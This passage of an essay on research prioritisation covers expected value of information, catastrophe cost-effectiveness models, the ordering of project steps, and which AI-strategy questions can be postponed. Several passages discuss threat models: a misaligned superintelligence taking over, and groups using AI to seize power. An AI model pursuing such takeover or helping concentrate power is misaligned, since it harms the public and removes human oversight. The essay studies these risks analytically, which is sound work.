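If ethical study instead had only a 10% chance of settling the question and otherwise left her where she was, she should, by the same arithmetic, spend no more than about two and a half years on it.

### What a year on each question returns

To compare research questions, you multiply the value of each answer by the chance of finding it, then divide by the time it takes. Suppose a researcher has a 10% chance of settling the funder's moral question in two years. The answer is worth 2 units, so her expected gain is 0.2 units, or 0.1 a year. She could instead study a threat question that she has a 60% chance of answering in one year. That answer is worth 1 unit to a different decision, so her expected gain is 0.6 units a year. Each year she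 spends on the moral question therefore has an expected gain of 0.1 units and an opportunity cost of 0.6.

So far the framework answer has guided only one decision. If it guided n similar decisions, each improved by 2 units, it would return 0.1 × n a year, and she should prefer it if n is greater than six. People disagree about whether framework answers guide that many decisions. Only decisions that the answer would change count toward n, which excludes grants that F1 and F2 both recommend and decisions made before the answer arrives.

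The threshold of six also depends on the 10% chance of settling the moral question, which is the hardest of these numbers to know. At 5%, the researcher needs more than twelve such decisions, and at 30%, more than two. The threat answer may also guide several decisions. If it guides three, the framework answer has to guide more than eighteen at the 10% chance.

People can sometimes learn by acting, without stopping to do research. Askell (2019), in *Evidence Neutrality and the Moral Value of Information*, considers two interventions with the same expected value, one with strong evidence behind it and one with little. Askell argues for the one with little evidence, because investing in it produces evidence about it, although many people would pick the other.

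We can illustrate this with the funder's numbers by changing the source of her uncertainty. Suppose X is a new safeguard that is equally likely to be worth 10 a year or 2 a year, and Y is a proven one worth 6. Over two years, funding Y gives her 12. If she funds X first, she can expect 6 in the first year. In the second year she can keep X if it was worth 10 or switch to Y if it was worth 2, so she can expect 8, for a total of 14.

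Askell's argument is harder to apply to existential risk. Funding a safeguard for a year would not show which moral view is right. It might not show whether the safeguard works either, since in most years there is no catastrophe with or without it. The argument applies best where a project gives some earlier sign of success, such as a government adopting a proposal or a detector finding a test pathogen.

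### Barrett's method for catastrophes

The units in these examples measure good done, but people disagree about how many units, or dollars, a global catastrophe would destroy. In *Value of GCR Information*, Barrett (2017) found that published estimates of the value of preventing one ranged from $10 billion to infinity. Economists often value deaths by assigning a dollar value to a statistical life. Barrett thinks this may be inappropriate for disasters on such a scale, and proposes a version of EVPI that avoids it.

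Barrett starts with a fault tree, a diagram of the events that could bring about some outcome. "Global catastrophe" stands at the top. Below it are the events that would each be enough to cause one, such as a large asteroid impact or a large nuclear war, and combinations of smaller events, such as a small impact together with a small war. If the separate causes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and are independent, then the total probability is

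p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

When all the probabilities are small, this is close to their sum.

An event counts as a global catastrophe if its harm passes a threshold, and all such events count equally. An intervention can therefore reduce the probability of catastrophe either by preventing the event, as deflecting an asteroid does, or by keeping its harm below the threshold, as stored food might after an impact. Stored food could also help after a nuclear war, so it reduces the risk on more than one branch of the tree.

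Next, Barrett compares protective measures by cost-effectiveness, meaning how much each one lowers the annual probability of catastrophe per dollar. The comparison can ignore severity because every catastrophe counts as equally bad. Research is then worth the most a funder could pay for it and still get as much risk reduction per dollar as she would have got without it.

Let p₀ be the annual probability of catastrophe if nobody acts, pₛ the probability with the best measure, and cₛ that measure's cost. The letter b marks values before the research and a marks values after it. If w is the most the funder should pay for the research, then

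(p₀ᵇ − pₛᵇ) / cₛᵇ = (p₀ᵃ − pₛᵃ) / (cₛᵃ + w).

Solving for w and averaging over all the possible findings gives Barrett's formula, which he calls the cost-effectiveness-based expected value of perfect information:

CEEVPI = E[ cₛᵇ × (p₀ᵃ − pₛᵃ) / (p₀ᵇ − pₛᵇ) − cₛᵃ ].

The research is worth up to what the final risk reduction would have cost at the old price, minus what it actually cost. Suppose that before any research the best measure costs $10 billion and lowers the annual probability by two in a million. Researchers then find a measure that lowers it by three in a million for $9 billion. At the old price, that reduction would have cost $15 billion, so the research was worth up to $6 billion.

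The averaging step is less secure than the rest. Barrett justifies it by assuming that costs and probabilities are uncorrelated. But once the findings determine which measure the funder picks, its cost and effect tend to rise together, because an expensive measure may also remove far more risk. The formula is therefore more reliable for estimating rough magnitudes than exact values.

### Asteroids, comets and nuclear war

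Barrett illustrates the method with two measures. The first, tracking asteroids and redirecting any that threaten the Earth, costs $250 million a year for 30 years, or $7.5 billion. The second, a year's food for everyone in the world, costs about $1,800 billion, at 70 cents per person per day for 7 billion people.

The model covers impacts by objects at least a kilometre across and, in one version, nuclear war. Barrett assumes that objects of this size strike about once in 300,000 years and that astronomers have already found 85% of the easily visible ones, none of which is a serious threat. Dark comets, which telescopes may miss until they are heading for the Earth, could pose no danger or strike up to four times as often. Barrett's most likely figure for nuclear war is one in 10,000 a year, with an upper limit of one in 1,000. Each measure removes between 10% and 90% of the risks it affects,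 but tracking affects only the visible objects. Barrett then ran the model 10,000 times, each time drawing a value for every uncertain number from its range.

| | With nuclear war | Without nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in annual catastrophe probability per dollar, tracking | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Fall in annual catastrophe probability per dollar, food | 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Probability that food is the better buy | 0.8 | 0.001 |
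| Probability that tracking is the better buy | 0.2 | 0.999 |
| Value of perfect information | $2 billion | $400 million |

An asteroid specialist who left out nuclear war would recommend tracking with near certainty. Including nuclear war reverses the recommendation, because stored food would also help after that much likelier disaster. It also makes perfect information worth five times as much, because the choice between food and tracking is closer and more of the possible findings would change it.

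So the value of a question about one danger depends on which other dangers the decision-maker is responsible for. How well stored food would protect survivors is among the most useful things to find out for someone responsible for both dangers, but it is almost irrelevant to the specialist, because tracking is the better option in nearly every run.

The $400 million figure is much less reliable than the $2 billion one. A probability of 0.001 means that food came out ahead in only about ten of the 10,000 runs. If information has value only where it changes the choice, those ten runs must average about $400 billion each to produce the $400 million figure. With nuclear war in scope, the choice changes in about 2,000 runs, with an average gain of $10 billion.

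To benefit in those ten runs, the funder would also have to buy $1,800 billion worth of food. Barrett assumes that budgets are not a constraint, but an agency with $10 billion to spend could not afford the stockpile, so it would gain nothing from learning that the stockpile was the better buy.

Barrett calls the models "very simple" and "notional" and intends them only to illustrate the method. He acknowledges that the ranges for how well each measure works are little more than guesses, and that the example does not use the latest sky surveys, many of which have lowered the estimated danger. He also acknowledges that it leaves out pandemics, in which stored food might also help. Because the probabilities don't change over time, he notes, the model can't show when to do the research or in what order. He adds that the value of perfect information is only an upper limit on what research is worth,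 since no real study would remove all the uncertainty.

The $2 billion is the value of resolving every uncertainty at once, which is an equally serious limit for a researcher choosing between questions. Barrett leaves the value of each separate answer to a later extension of the method, and dividing up the total would not give those values.

Suppose a funder must choose between a safe project worth 11 units and a risky one worth 20 if moral view F1 is right and a certain threat is serious, and nothing otherwise. The two conditions are independent and each has a probability of one half, so the risky project has an expected value of 5. If the funder learns that F1 is right, the expected value rises to 10, which is still less than 11. She would choose the safe project anyway, so the moral answer alone is worth nothing to her. The same is true of the answer about the threat. With both answers,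 she has a one in four chance of learning that the risky project is worth 20, which is 9 more than the safe one, so the pair is worth 2.25. If a philosopher and a threat specialist each calculated the value of their own work separately, both would conclude that they should work on something else.

### From single questions to integrated assessment

Barrett proposes that analysts begin a real assessment by including as many dangers and protective measures as they can, with only rough upper and lower bounds for each number. They would then use value-of-information calculations to decide which numbers to study more closely, and repeat the process as the model improved. This method can help set a research agenda as well as choose protective measures.

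Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, develop this plan at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the think tank they founded in 2011. They first ask what the risks are, how big they are, what actions would reduce them, and by how much. Because actions often affect several risks, they then ask the same questions about systems of risks and sets of actions.

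They also add a budget, which Barrett's example left out. Choosing protective measures then becomes a "knapsack problem", named after a traveller deciding what to pack in a limited space. Barrett had suggested buying the most cost-effective measure first, then the next, until the money runs out. This method is simple, but it can miss the best combination. Suppose the budget is 10. Measure A costs 6 and removes 7 units of risk, while B and C each cost 5 and remove 5. A removes the most risk per dollar, but buying it leaves too little money for B or C. Buying B and C together would remove 10 units instead of 7. A study showing that A is slightly better than expected would be worth nothing to a funder with this budget, because B and C would still be the better purchase.

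Baum and Barrett's distinction between synergies and trade-offs also helps show which questions are worth answering. Measures that make society more resilient, such as spare capacity in supply chains or local food production, reduce the harm from many disasters. If a measure would help against both nuclear war and volcanic eruptions, research on which risk is greater is worth less to the decision about whether to adopt it.

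Risk estimates that would be useless for planning food stockpiles can become valuable when an action lowers one risk and raises another. Baum and Barrett give the example of deciding whether to launch an artificial superintelligence, meaning AI with far greater intelligence than humans. If its goals were unsafe, it could cause a catastrophe, and if they were safe, it might help prevent several others. Whether to launch it therefore depends on how dangerous the world would be without it, so the size of the other risks could decide the matter.

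Baum and Barrett consider the aftermath of catastrophes the largest area of uncertainty in the field, and one that is poorly studied because researchers have concentrated on causes. Uncertainty alone doesn't make a question worth studying, but the answer to this one could plausibly change decisions. Barrett's range of 10% to 90% for the effect of stored food largely reflects uncertainty about the aftermath, and a funder who believed the effect was near the low end would choose quite differently from one who believed it was near the high end.

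All these calculations assume that somebody will act on what researchers find. MacAskill and his co-authors give the example of an ice-cream seller who is too lazy to book a stall whatever the weather, so a forecast is worth nothing to him. Baum and Barrett note that Mikhail Gorbachev said research on nuclear winter influenced him to reduce the danger from nuclear weapons, but that many people reject expert advice on vaccines and climate change for cultural, political or economic reasons. If a finding has only a one in four chance of reaching someone willing to use it, a researcher should divide its value by four before comparing it with anything else.

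The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to measure how informative questions are. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed experts to find questions whose answers would reveal most about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely extinction would be given each possible answer. According to the institute's summary, the questions from the interviews that would have answers by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

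Eight people is a small sample, and their estimates are as hard to check as any others about extinction. The study also measures how much people would learn about an outcome by answering a question, not how much the answer would improve a decision. Still, a ninefold difference suggests that people interested in a subject often ask questions whose answers would teach them little about it, and that taking a few hours to choose the question could be well worth the time.

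### Which step of a project to do first

Once a researcher has chosen a question, she has to decide which part of the work to do first. Steinhardt (2018), in *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, considers projects with several steps that all have to succeed. Many people begin with the easy steps. Steinhardt used to do this too, and often found that the hard step was impossible and the earlier work had been wasted. He advises reducing uncertainty as fast as possible, which means starting with the step that has the highest chance of failure per unit of time.

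Suppose our researcher wants to know whether better masks would contain an engineered pandemic. She needs data from hospitals. Finding out whether they will share it will take half a month, and there is a 20% chance that they won't. She also needs a model of how the disease would spread, which will take three months to build and has a 60% chance of failing. If she asks the hospitals first, she has an 80% chance of going on to the model, so her expected time is 0.5 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.9 months. If she builds the model first, it is 3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 3.2 months.

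The model is more likely to fail, but its chance of failure per month is 0.2, compared with 0.4 for the hospitals. If she discovers early that a project is doomed, she has more time for her next best one, so a good order lowers the opportunity cost of trying something risky.

Steinhardt gives two methods for finding the best order, and they don't always agree. In one of his examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes and has a 10% chance of failure, and a hard one takes four hours and has a 60% chance. If you discover a failure only at the end of a task, you should do the easy one first. This saves an average of 24 minutes, compared with 18 if you do the hard one first. But if a failure is equally likely to show up at any moment while you work, the right measure is

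failure rate = ln(1/p) / T,

where p is the chance of success and T is the time the task takes. This gives about 0.21 per hour for the easy task and 0.23 for the hard one, so the hard one should come first, though only just. For the masks project, both methods put the hospitals first.

The first method doesn't require comparing every possible order of the steps, but Steinhardt thinks it does, so he prefers the failure rate for long projects. Swapping two neighbouring steps doesn't affect the time spent on any of the others, so you can compare steps in pairs. The best order is then by chance of failure divided by time, from highest to lowest.

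You can often save time by running a quick test of a step before carrying it out. Steinhardt calls this de-risking. Suppose our researcher could spend a week on a crude version of her model that would expose half of the possible failures. If she does this first, then asks the hospitals, and then builds the full model, her expected time falls from 2.9 months to about 2.3.

The evidence for these rules is mostly Steinhardt's own experience. He made little progress for over a year before using them, then finished a project about every four months, though he says other changes helped too. He says that the numbers in his examples are made up and that in practice he sorts chances of success into rough groups. He also warns against treating one failed attempt as proof that an approach can't work, since there may be many other ways to try it. This warning applies especially to framework questions,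 where a philosopher can fail for years without learning whether the question has an answer.

Steinhardt's rule applies when a decision needs two answers together, as in the example where the moral view and the threat each had to turn out a certain way. It doesn't help a researcher choose between unrelated projects, because she can't learn anything about one from the failure of the other. In the example, if the moral question takes two years, the threat question takes one, and each has an even chance of ruling out the risky project, she should start with the threat question. She can then expect to finish in 2 years, compared with 2.5 if she starts with the moral question. This assumes the moral answer has no other use. If it would also guide other funders' decisions, the two years would be useful even if the answer ruled out this project, and she might do better to start there.

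## Which answers are needed soon and which can wait

So far, we have credited a researcher with the full value of any answer she finds. But someone else might have answered the question later, in which case her work only makes the answer available sooner. The value of having it sooner depends on what happens in the meantime.

### What it is worth to know sooner

In chapter 15 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes a discovery as making information available earlier than it otherwise would have been. The value of a discovery is therefore the value of having the information sooner, which may be much less than the value of the information itself. On this view, even a proof that takes great skill gives the world only one extra year of knowing it if someone else would have found it a year later. The chapter opens with a joke that the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows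 that the winner was capable of doing something important and didn't. Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends V*, expects the chapter to anger his fellow mathematicians because of this joke.

This is easiest to calculate when a decision has a deadline. Suppose an answer is worth v if it arrives before some date D, such as the launch of a dangerous technology, and nothing if it arrives later. Nobody knows D in advance. Without our researcher the answer would arrive at t₀, and with her it arrives earlier, at t₁. It is in time with probability P(D > t₀) if she works on something else and P(D > t₁) if she works on it. Her contribution is the difference:

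gain = v × P(t₁ < D ≤ t₀).

She makes a difference only if the deadline falls after her answer and before the one that would have come anyway.

Suppose the answer to a safety question is worth 100 units if it arrives before a deadline that is equally likely to fall at any time in the next twenty years. If a researcher can answer it in three years and others would have taken seven, there is a 4 in 20 chance that the deadline falls in between, so her work is worth 20 units. Her work would be worth nothing if everyone knew that the deadline was two years away, because she would be too late, or ten years away, because the others would be in time without her.

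A theorem in pure mathematics usually has no deadline, so the formula gives zero. This slightly understates the value of an early proof, since people can enjoy the theorem during the extra years. If knowing it is worth 1 unit a year for a thousand years, or 1,000 units in all, a mathematician who proves it ten years early adds 10 units. Finding the theorem early is therefore worth half as much as finding the safety answer early, although the theorem itself is worth ten times as much.

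Bostrom grants that a slightly earlier solution can be immensely valuable if someone uses it immediately. That use may be further theoretical work, but only if the work is itself important and urgent. A philosophical question is therefore not urgent merely because other philosophers are waiting for the answer.

Haggstrom noticed an odd consequence of this way of counting. Two teams announced proofs of Parisi's conjecture on the same day. Suppose that they worked independently, a second proof adds nothing to the first, and mathematicians would have waited another ten years without either team. (Haggstrom says that the second assumption is plainly false and the third is speculation.) Then the two teams together brought the proof forward by ten years, but neither team individually made it arrive any sooner, because the other would have supplied it the same day.

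Most of the oddity disappears if you do the calculation before the work begins, when researchers have to choose. If each team has an even chance of success, one team working alone brings the proof forward by five years on average. Adding the second team raises the chance that at least one succeeds from 50% to 75%, which brings the proof forward by another two and a half years on average. So the second team is worth half as much as the first, and a funder could reasonably pay for both.

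A reader of Haggstrom's post objected that people rarely know when they will need a result. Google's early method of ranking web pages relied on the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which is over a hundred years old. Google would have lost nothing if the proof had come fifty years later, but a delay of 200 years would have mattered. The reader agreed that some needs, such as new antibiotics, are obviously urgent, but thought most research isn't. Haggstrom replied that this is terribly hard to judge, but researchers have to choose under uncertainty anyway.

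The formula already allows for an unknown date. Not knowing when a theorem will be needed makes proving it sooner less valuable, but still useful. If the need is equally likely to arise at any time in the next 400 years, proving the theorem ten years sooner has a 1 in 40 chance of making it available to someone who would otherwise have to wait.

### Postponing the eternal questions

Bostrom concludes that philosophers and mathematicians could put off some "eternal questions", such as the fundamental nature of reality, for a little while. He reasons that these questions have no deadline and that superintelligent machines, or even people with moderately enhanced minds, would answer them better than anyone alive today. So even someone who cares only about eternal questions may contribute most to answering them by helping ensure that humanity has more capable successors.

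In a footnote he limits the claim, suggesting only that, at the margin, some of the best minds might move to theoretical problems where it matters whether the solution comes a little sooner. He isn't asking everyone to give up pure mathematics or philosophy, and he thinks it is probably very good that some people follow their curiosity. His suggestion assumes that the people who move would be good at the new problems, so a geometer who would achieve almost nothing in AI safety has no reason to switch.

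The best objection Haggstrom can think of is that the value of mathematics may lie in the human effort of discovery, but he finds this arbitrary. People may prefer songs by human composers, but hardly anyone except professional mathematicians can enjoy a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so accepting the objection comes close to making taxpayers pay for mathematicians' pleasure. A reader replied that mathematicians try to understand structures, and that theorems are only a by-product. Haggstrom agreed, but asked why unenhanced humans had to do the understanding.

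*Superintelligence 29*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, lists two tests Bostrom uses besides urgency. Work should be "robustly positive", meaning good in many scenarios and on many moral views, and "elastic", meaning that a little extra effort achieves a lot. He thinks strategic analysis passes both tests, as does building a base of capable supporters who take the future seriously and can respond to new information.

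Some members of the reading group questioned the robustness test. Suppose two moral views are equally likely, and project A is worth 20 units on one and −12 on the other, while project B is worth 3 on both. A has the higher expected value, 4 against 3, so they asked why anyone should choose B. One member suspected Bostrom of ambiguity aversion, an irrational dislike of unknown odds, but also suggested that the test could be defended because people may tend to overestimate the good their projects do and underestimate the harm. If the true figures for A are 16 and −14, its expected value is 1, and B is better. The test therefore makes sense as a correction for optimism, though Bostrom doesn't argue for it on those grounds.

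Low elasticity can count against working on a question even when the question matters a great deal. The reading group discussed a remark by Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu Research, that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. The problem might be real in hundreds of years, but he saw no way to work on it productively now. In the formula's terms, Ng was claiming that effort today would leave t₁ equal to t₀.

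A member of the group found this somewhat reasonable for technical work, but pointed out that an overcrowded Mars would be easy to notice. With AI, the moment when safety research becomes possible may not be obvious, and may come too late for the research to help. The member suggested that sceptics say in advance what sign would change their minds, such as an AI passing some test of human-like performance.

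Another member thought Bostrom had underrated philosophy. The hardest questions in *Superintelligence* are about value, including what "value" means, and philosophy lags behind every other subject relevant to them. On this view, a world dictator who wanted to reduce existential risk should slow down all of science until philosophy caught up.

Bostrom can accept part of this objection, since he says that some philosophical problems are relevant to existential risk and wants more people to work on them. But the objection shows that you can't tell how urgent a question is from its subject. If engineers have to decide what a powerful AI system should aim at before they switch it on, they need an answer by then to a question that philosophers have debated for centuries.

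*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of an AI system instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the President. Before they release it, its designers need some rule for how confident the system must be that a presidential order is unconstitutional before it refuses. They can write a sensible rule without knowing what ultimately makes anything valuable.

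The objection would be stronger if the first powerful system's goals were permanent, because a mistake about value would then last. If people could correct the system later, they could postpone more of the philosophy.

### What aligned superintelligence could take over

MacAskill and Moorhouse examine a bolder case for postponement. They expect an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do so much research that a century of technological progress takes less than ten years. This would bring new weapons, new ways to seize power and perhaps conscious machines in quick succession.

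A sceptic could say that researchers today should work on alignment and leave the other problems. If superintelligence is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers didn't intend, it may take over, and then the other problems no longer matter. If it is aligned, people can ask it to solve them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some work. If AI will soon make drug discovery much faster, a chemist who searches for drugs by hand makes a difference only until that AI arrives. In the formula, t₀ becomes the date when AI would supply the answer, and many questions have no deadline before that date.

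Some problems arrive before AI is advanced enough to help solve them. AI may be able to damage public reasoning, for example through persuasive falsehoods, before it can help people govern such systems. A group of people might also use moderately capable AI to take control of a country or an AI company. That group would then control a later superintelligence, so nobody else could ask it to restore the balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger comes earlier than a takeover by AI itself, since it must be easier for AI systems to help powerful humans take over than to do it alone.

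Sometimes people can delay a problem until help is available. For example, countries could agree that nobody will send probes to settle other star systems for now. This would leave time to ask superintelligent advisers how to govern space before anyone had claimed much of it, but countries would have to make the agreement before those advisers were available.

In other cases, the chance to deal with a problem comes well before the problem itself, often because early rules set precedents. Governments are now working out norms for autonomous weapons, and these norms could affect how large their drone armies eventually become. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and point out that the last significant one has stood almost unchanged for nearly sixty years.

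Other questions need early answers because of time lags. Countries can take years to negotiate a treaty, and superintelligence might not speed this up much. Politicians and chief executives usually stay in their posts for years, so the people in charge during an intelligence explosion may have taken office well before it. They will also rely partly on what they already know, because they may not have time to learn the background once events speed up.

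The last kind of window lasts only while countries don't know who will win. Suppose the United States and China each promise to share power and resources with the other if they develop superintelligence first. A country may prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of having them all, because the first fifth is worth far more to it than the last. If the value of resources is the square root of the share a country holds, the guarantee is worth 0.45 and the gamble 0.2. Both countries therefore have a reason to sign before the outcome is known, but the winner has no reason to share afterwards.

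Work done now can also affect when superintelligence helps, how it helps, and whom it helps. Researchers can get this help sooner by collecting good data or stating problems clearly enough for AI to work on them. Governments can rewrite rules that stop officials from using advanced systems. Developers can decide whether an AI adviser flatters or challenges its user, and whether it will help a politician pursue narrow self-interest. It is also undecided whether such advisers will be available to only a few company leaders, to the general public, or to some group in between.

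Making AI assistance arrive sooner can be worth more than answering a question directly, because it moves t₀ earlier for many questions at once. In the safety example, each year of progress was worth 5% of the answer's value. Someone who made AI assistance arrive three months earlier for fifty such questions would gain 1.25% on each, or 62.5% of the value of one answer in total. By comparison, our researcher gained 20% by answering a single question four years early.

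MacAskill and Moorhouse argue mostly from examples, many of which concern treaties, norms and appointments. Applying these to research means working backwards from the action. If a treaty must be in force in ten years and will take six to negotiate, a researcher who wants to influence its terms has four years. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that work on threats from concentrated power and highly destructive technologies can't wait. They think some other topics mostly can, including nanotechnology and technologies for reshaping human preferences, though they would still like a few people to develop expertise in them.

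### Sorting four questions

Whole topics are usually too broad to sort this way. *Which questions can't we punt?* ("punt" means "put off"), an Effective Altruism Forum essay on AI strategy, divides topics into parts that people need to understand soon and parts that later researchers could handle better. The table does the same for four topics.

| Topic | Work to do soon | Work that can probably wait |
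|---|---|---|
| Moral status of AI systems | Provisional rules for systems that might be conscious | A complete theory of which systems are conscious |
| Population ethics | Guidance for current grants and for irreversible decisions | The correct theory |
| Settlement of other star systems | Whether to agree on a temporary ban | How to divide up the galaxies |
| Pandemics engineered with AI | When the danger will arise, and defences that take years to build | Defences against pathogens that only far more advanced AI could design |

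AI systems have moral status if their interests matter for their own sake. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect companies to build vast numbers of AI systems before anyone knows, or agrees, whether they are sentient. Early laws and habits could then affect how people treat these systems for a long time. They therefore favour cheap provisional measures and research into which decisions will be hard to reverse. They would put off detailed questions, such as exactly how companies should respond when an AI system reports on its own feelings. A reader who supports current research on AI welfare thought the best reason to do it now is to avoid locking in bad norms. That reason supports work on the norms much more strongly than it supports looking for a theory of consciousness.

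Population ethics includes the dispute over whether extinction is worse because it would prevent future happy lives. The answer affects a choice funders make every year, between reducing extinction risk and helping people alive today, so each year of delay means another year of grants made without it. The dispute otherwise looks like one of Bostrom's eternal questions. MacAskill and Moorhouse list population ethics among the fields that people don't yet fully understand, and think that an intelligence explosion could bring conceptual breakthroughs that change how people see the other challenges.

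This is a good reason to work on population ethics only if a researcher has some chance of settling it, or at least of changing how funders give. The case would be stronger if governments were about to make a permanent decision that depended on the answer, such as setting a limit on how many digital people anyone may create. Governments could instead choose a rule that they can change later, and then more of the philosophy could wait.

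The two works seem to disagree about space. The essay expects people to settle questions about dividing up galaxies only after they have much more AI advice, and would postpone most of the work. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the treaty discussions create unusually pressing opportunities. But they want restrictions, possibly temporary, on who may take resources, and people can negotiate these without knowing how to divide the galaxies fairly.

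Engineered pandemics are the clearest case for working now, though the essay leaves open whether AI will make them a severe danger early or only later. Answering that question could itself help other researchers decide what to do next. A reader pointed out that strategy research is almost entirely thinking, which AI could speed up enormously, whereas systems for detecting and stopping a disease have unavoidable delays. Even excellent advice from a superintelligence would be of little use without the laboratories and factories to carry it out.

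### How much work to put off

*Which questions can't we punt?* recommends putting off later-stage questions unless there is a positive reason to think them timely. The reason is that AI could make the world's capacity for strategy research a hundred times greater than it is today. A year of human work done now would then look tiny, and would have been useful mainly if it informed a decision made before then or made the AI help arrive sooner. The essay still recommends a quick first attempt at many questions, in case researchers are wrong about what can wait.

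One reader accepted this for any question that was certain to get a hundred times as much work before its answer was needed, then calculated what follows if the extra work is only likely. Suppose AI is equally likely to do all of that work in time or none of it. A human contribution made now keeps less than 1% of its value if AI does the work and all of its value if AI doesn't, so its expected value is about half of what it would have been without AI.

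Halving the value doesn't always change a researcher's choice, since her best project in one area is often more than twice as good as her best in another. A 90% chance of AI help cuts the value to about a tenth, which would change many more choices.

The reader also applied this to the whole field. If returns are logarithmic, the value of one more worker is proportional to q/R, where q is the chance that AI doesn't do the work in time and R is the number of people already working on the question. The last worker on each question is equally valuable when R is proportional to q, so a question with a 90% chance of ample AI help should get a tenth as many people as an equally important one with no chance of it. That is still far more than a quick first attempt would need. The calculation assumes that AI help is all or nothing, which the reader thought unlikely but wasn't sure how to relax.

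One of the essay's writers agreed with the mathematics but doubted that a simple discount was the best way to think about it. Work on a postponable question is useful mainly in futures where AI help doesn't arrive in time, so its value depends on how much it could achieve in those futures. If it could achieve twice as much there as usual, it keeps its full value even with a 50% chance of AI help. If it could achieve only half as much, it keeps a quarter of its value at the same odds. The writer thought such futures looked significantly worse, but didn't know whether people today had more or less influence over them.

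They also disagreed about how confident anyone could be that help would come. The writer thought 90% confidence was often reasonable. For example, someone living before the industrial revolution might sensibly have predicted that people would be able to do far more thinking about space strategy before anyone reached the Moon. The reader thought 90% was hard to reach because outside researchers might not have access to the best systems, they might need an answer early to win people over to it, and AI might become excellent at engineering well before it was any good at philosophy.

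Another reader gave a reason to do some of the postponable work anyway: people who have worked on a question are better able to hand it to AI and judge the results, just as it is easier to hire for a job you know how to do well. This reader also wondered whether strategy researchers should concentrate on making the handover go well instead of doing strategy at all.

### Which questions AI may be able to answer

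How much to discount a question depends partly on whether AI is getting better at answering questions of that kind. Progress is easiest to measure on questions with agreed answers.

MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a test of hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry. In early 2023, the best language models did little better on it than someone guessing at random. Two years later, they outscored people who had or were studying for PhDs in those subjects.

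In early 2025, expert forecasters still did better than the best language models, though MacAskill and Moorhouse, writing at that time, thought AI could eventually overtake the experts.

Neither comparison directly tests whether AI can do philosophy or strategy. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to give the largest speedup to fields where people make progress by reasoning, without slow experiments. Population ethics resembles mathematics in this way. But mathematicians can usually tell when they have a proof, and a computer can often check it, whereas philosophers don't agree on what would settle the dispute over future lives. An AI system could therefore produce many papers on that dispute without getting closer to an answer.

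*Which questions can't we punt?* assigns some foundational questions to humans because AI may learn to do strategy research with existing concepts before it can invent better ones. In that case, concepts that people develop now would make all the later AI work more useful. One reader was sceptical, because developing concepts is the slowest kind of work and the hardest to evaluate. If nobody can tell whether a new concept is an improvement, that is a problem for human researchers as well as for AI.

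A correct answer from an AI system has no effect until somebody acts on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that AI's success on questions people can check will lead people to trust it on questions they can't. But they also worry that people will become more stubborn as they learn how persuasive AI can be, and will ignore important new ideas. So t₀ should be the date when decision-makers would accept an AI system's answer, which could be years after the system finds it.

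There may also be questions that people ought to answer for themselves, however good AI becomes. *What would adults in the room know about AI risk* distinguishes these from questions that AI can't yet answer well, and warns that people may leave too much to AI or too little.

The moral status of AI systems is a difficult question to leave to AI systems themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that developers will have a commercial reason to train their systems to say that they aren't sentient, whether or not it is true. Before anyone could rely on a system's answer, researchers would need to work out how to tell whether it came from good reasoning or from its training.

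## When different kinds of work are worth most

A deadline affects both which question people should ask and what kind of work they should do. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asked when an hour of work does the most good if the danger is decades away. He described one effect that makes work more valuable later and four that make it more valuable earlier.

### Reasons to wait and reasons to start

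Ord's reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell how likely it is, what form it will take and what would help. He imagines someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe. She may then find that AI wasn't the main danger, that she worked on the wrong part of it, that mainstream AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that regulating their research mattered more. If she had waited, she would have known better what to work on.

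In *Broad Timelines*, an essay dated 19 March 2026, Ord mentions that nine years earlier there were no large language models, and nobody had published the transformer, the design behind them. Anyone who did technical safety research in 2014 was preparing for systems that nobody yet knew how to build.

The first reason to start early is course setting, which means changing the direction of other people's work. Suppose 100 specialists are preparing for the wrong danger, and the one they should be preparing for is 30 years away. Redirecting them now would save 3,000 person-years of work, compared with only 1,000 if it happened in 20 years. Much research on framework questions is course setting. But course setting is also subject to nearsightedness, since the people who do it earliest know the least about which direction is right.

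Self-improvement covers anything that makes a person or organisation permanently more capable and needs little upkeep, such as a degree, better time management or political influence. Suppose a two-year course makes a researcher 20% more productive. If she has 40 working years left, she gives up two years of work and gains the equivalent of 7.6. If she has ten left, she gains only 1.6, so the course isn't worth taking.

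Growth means using labour now to get more labour later. Ord expects that money kept in a bank or the stock market could buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruiting can do much better, because new supporters recruit others. He thinks an hour of early recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of labour later. That would take growth of about 17% a year for nearly thirty years, but movements grow more slowly once they have reached the people who are easiest to persuade. Ord also warns that rapid growth can change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

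Serial depth is the number of steps people have to complete one after another. Builders can't start the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are. If a safety problem needs eight successive discoveries that take two years each, researchers must begin at least sixteen years before the deadline, and hiring more people near the end won't make up for a late start. Ord is less certain of this effect than of the others. The examples he knows from business involve a couple of years at most, which is a reason to avoid leaving everything to the last year, but not to start decades ahead.

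He concludes that people should do general work first and specific research later. Money, advocates and political influence will be useful whatever the danger turns out to be, whereas research on one danger may target the wrong one. He suggests that the best career advice might change over the decades, from movement building or course setting, to gathering flexible resources, to specialist technical work.

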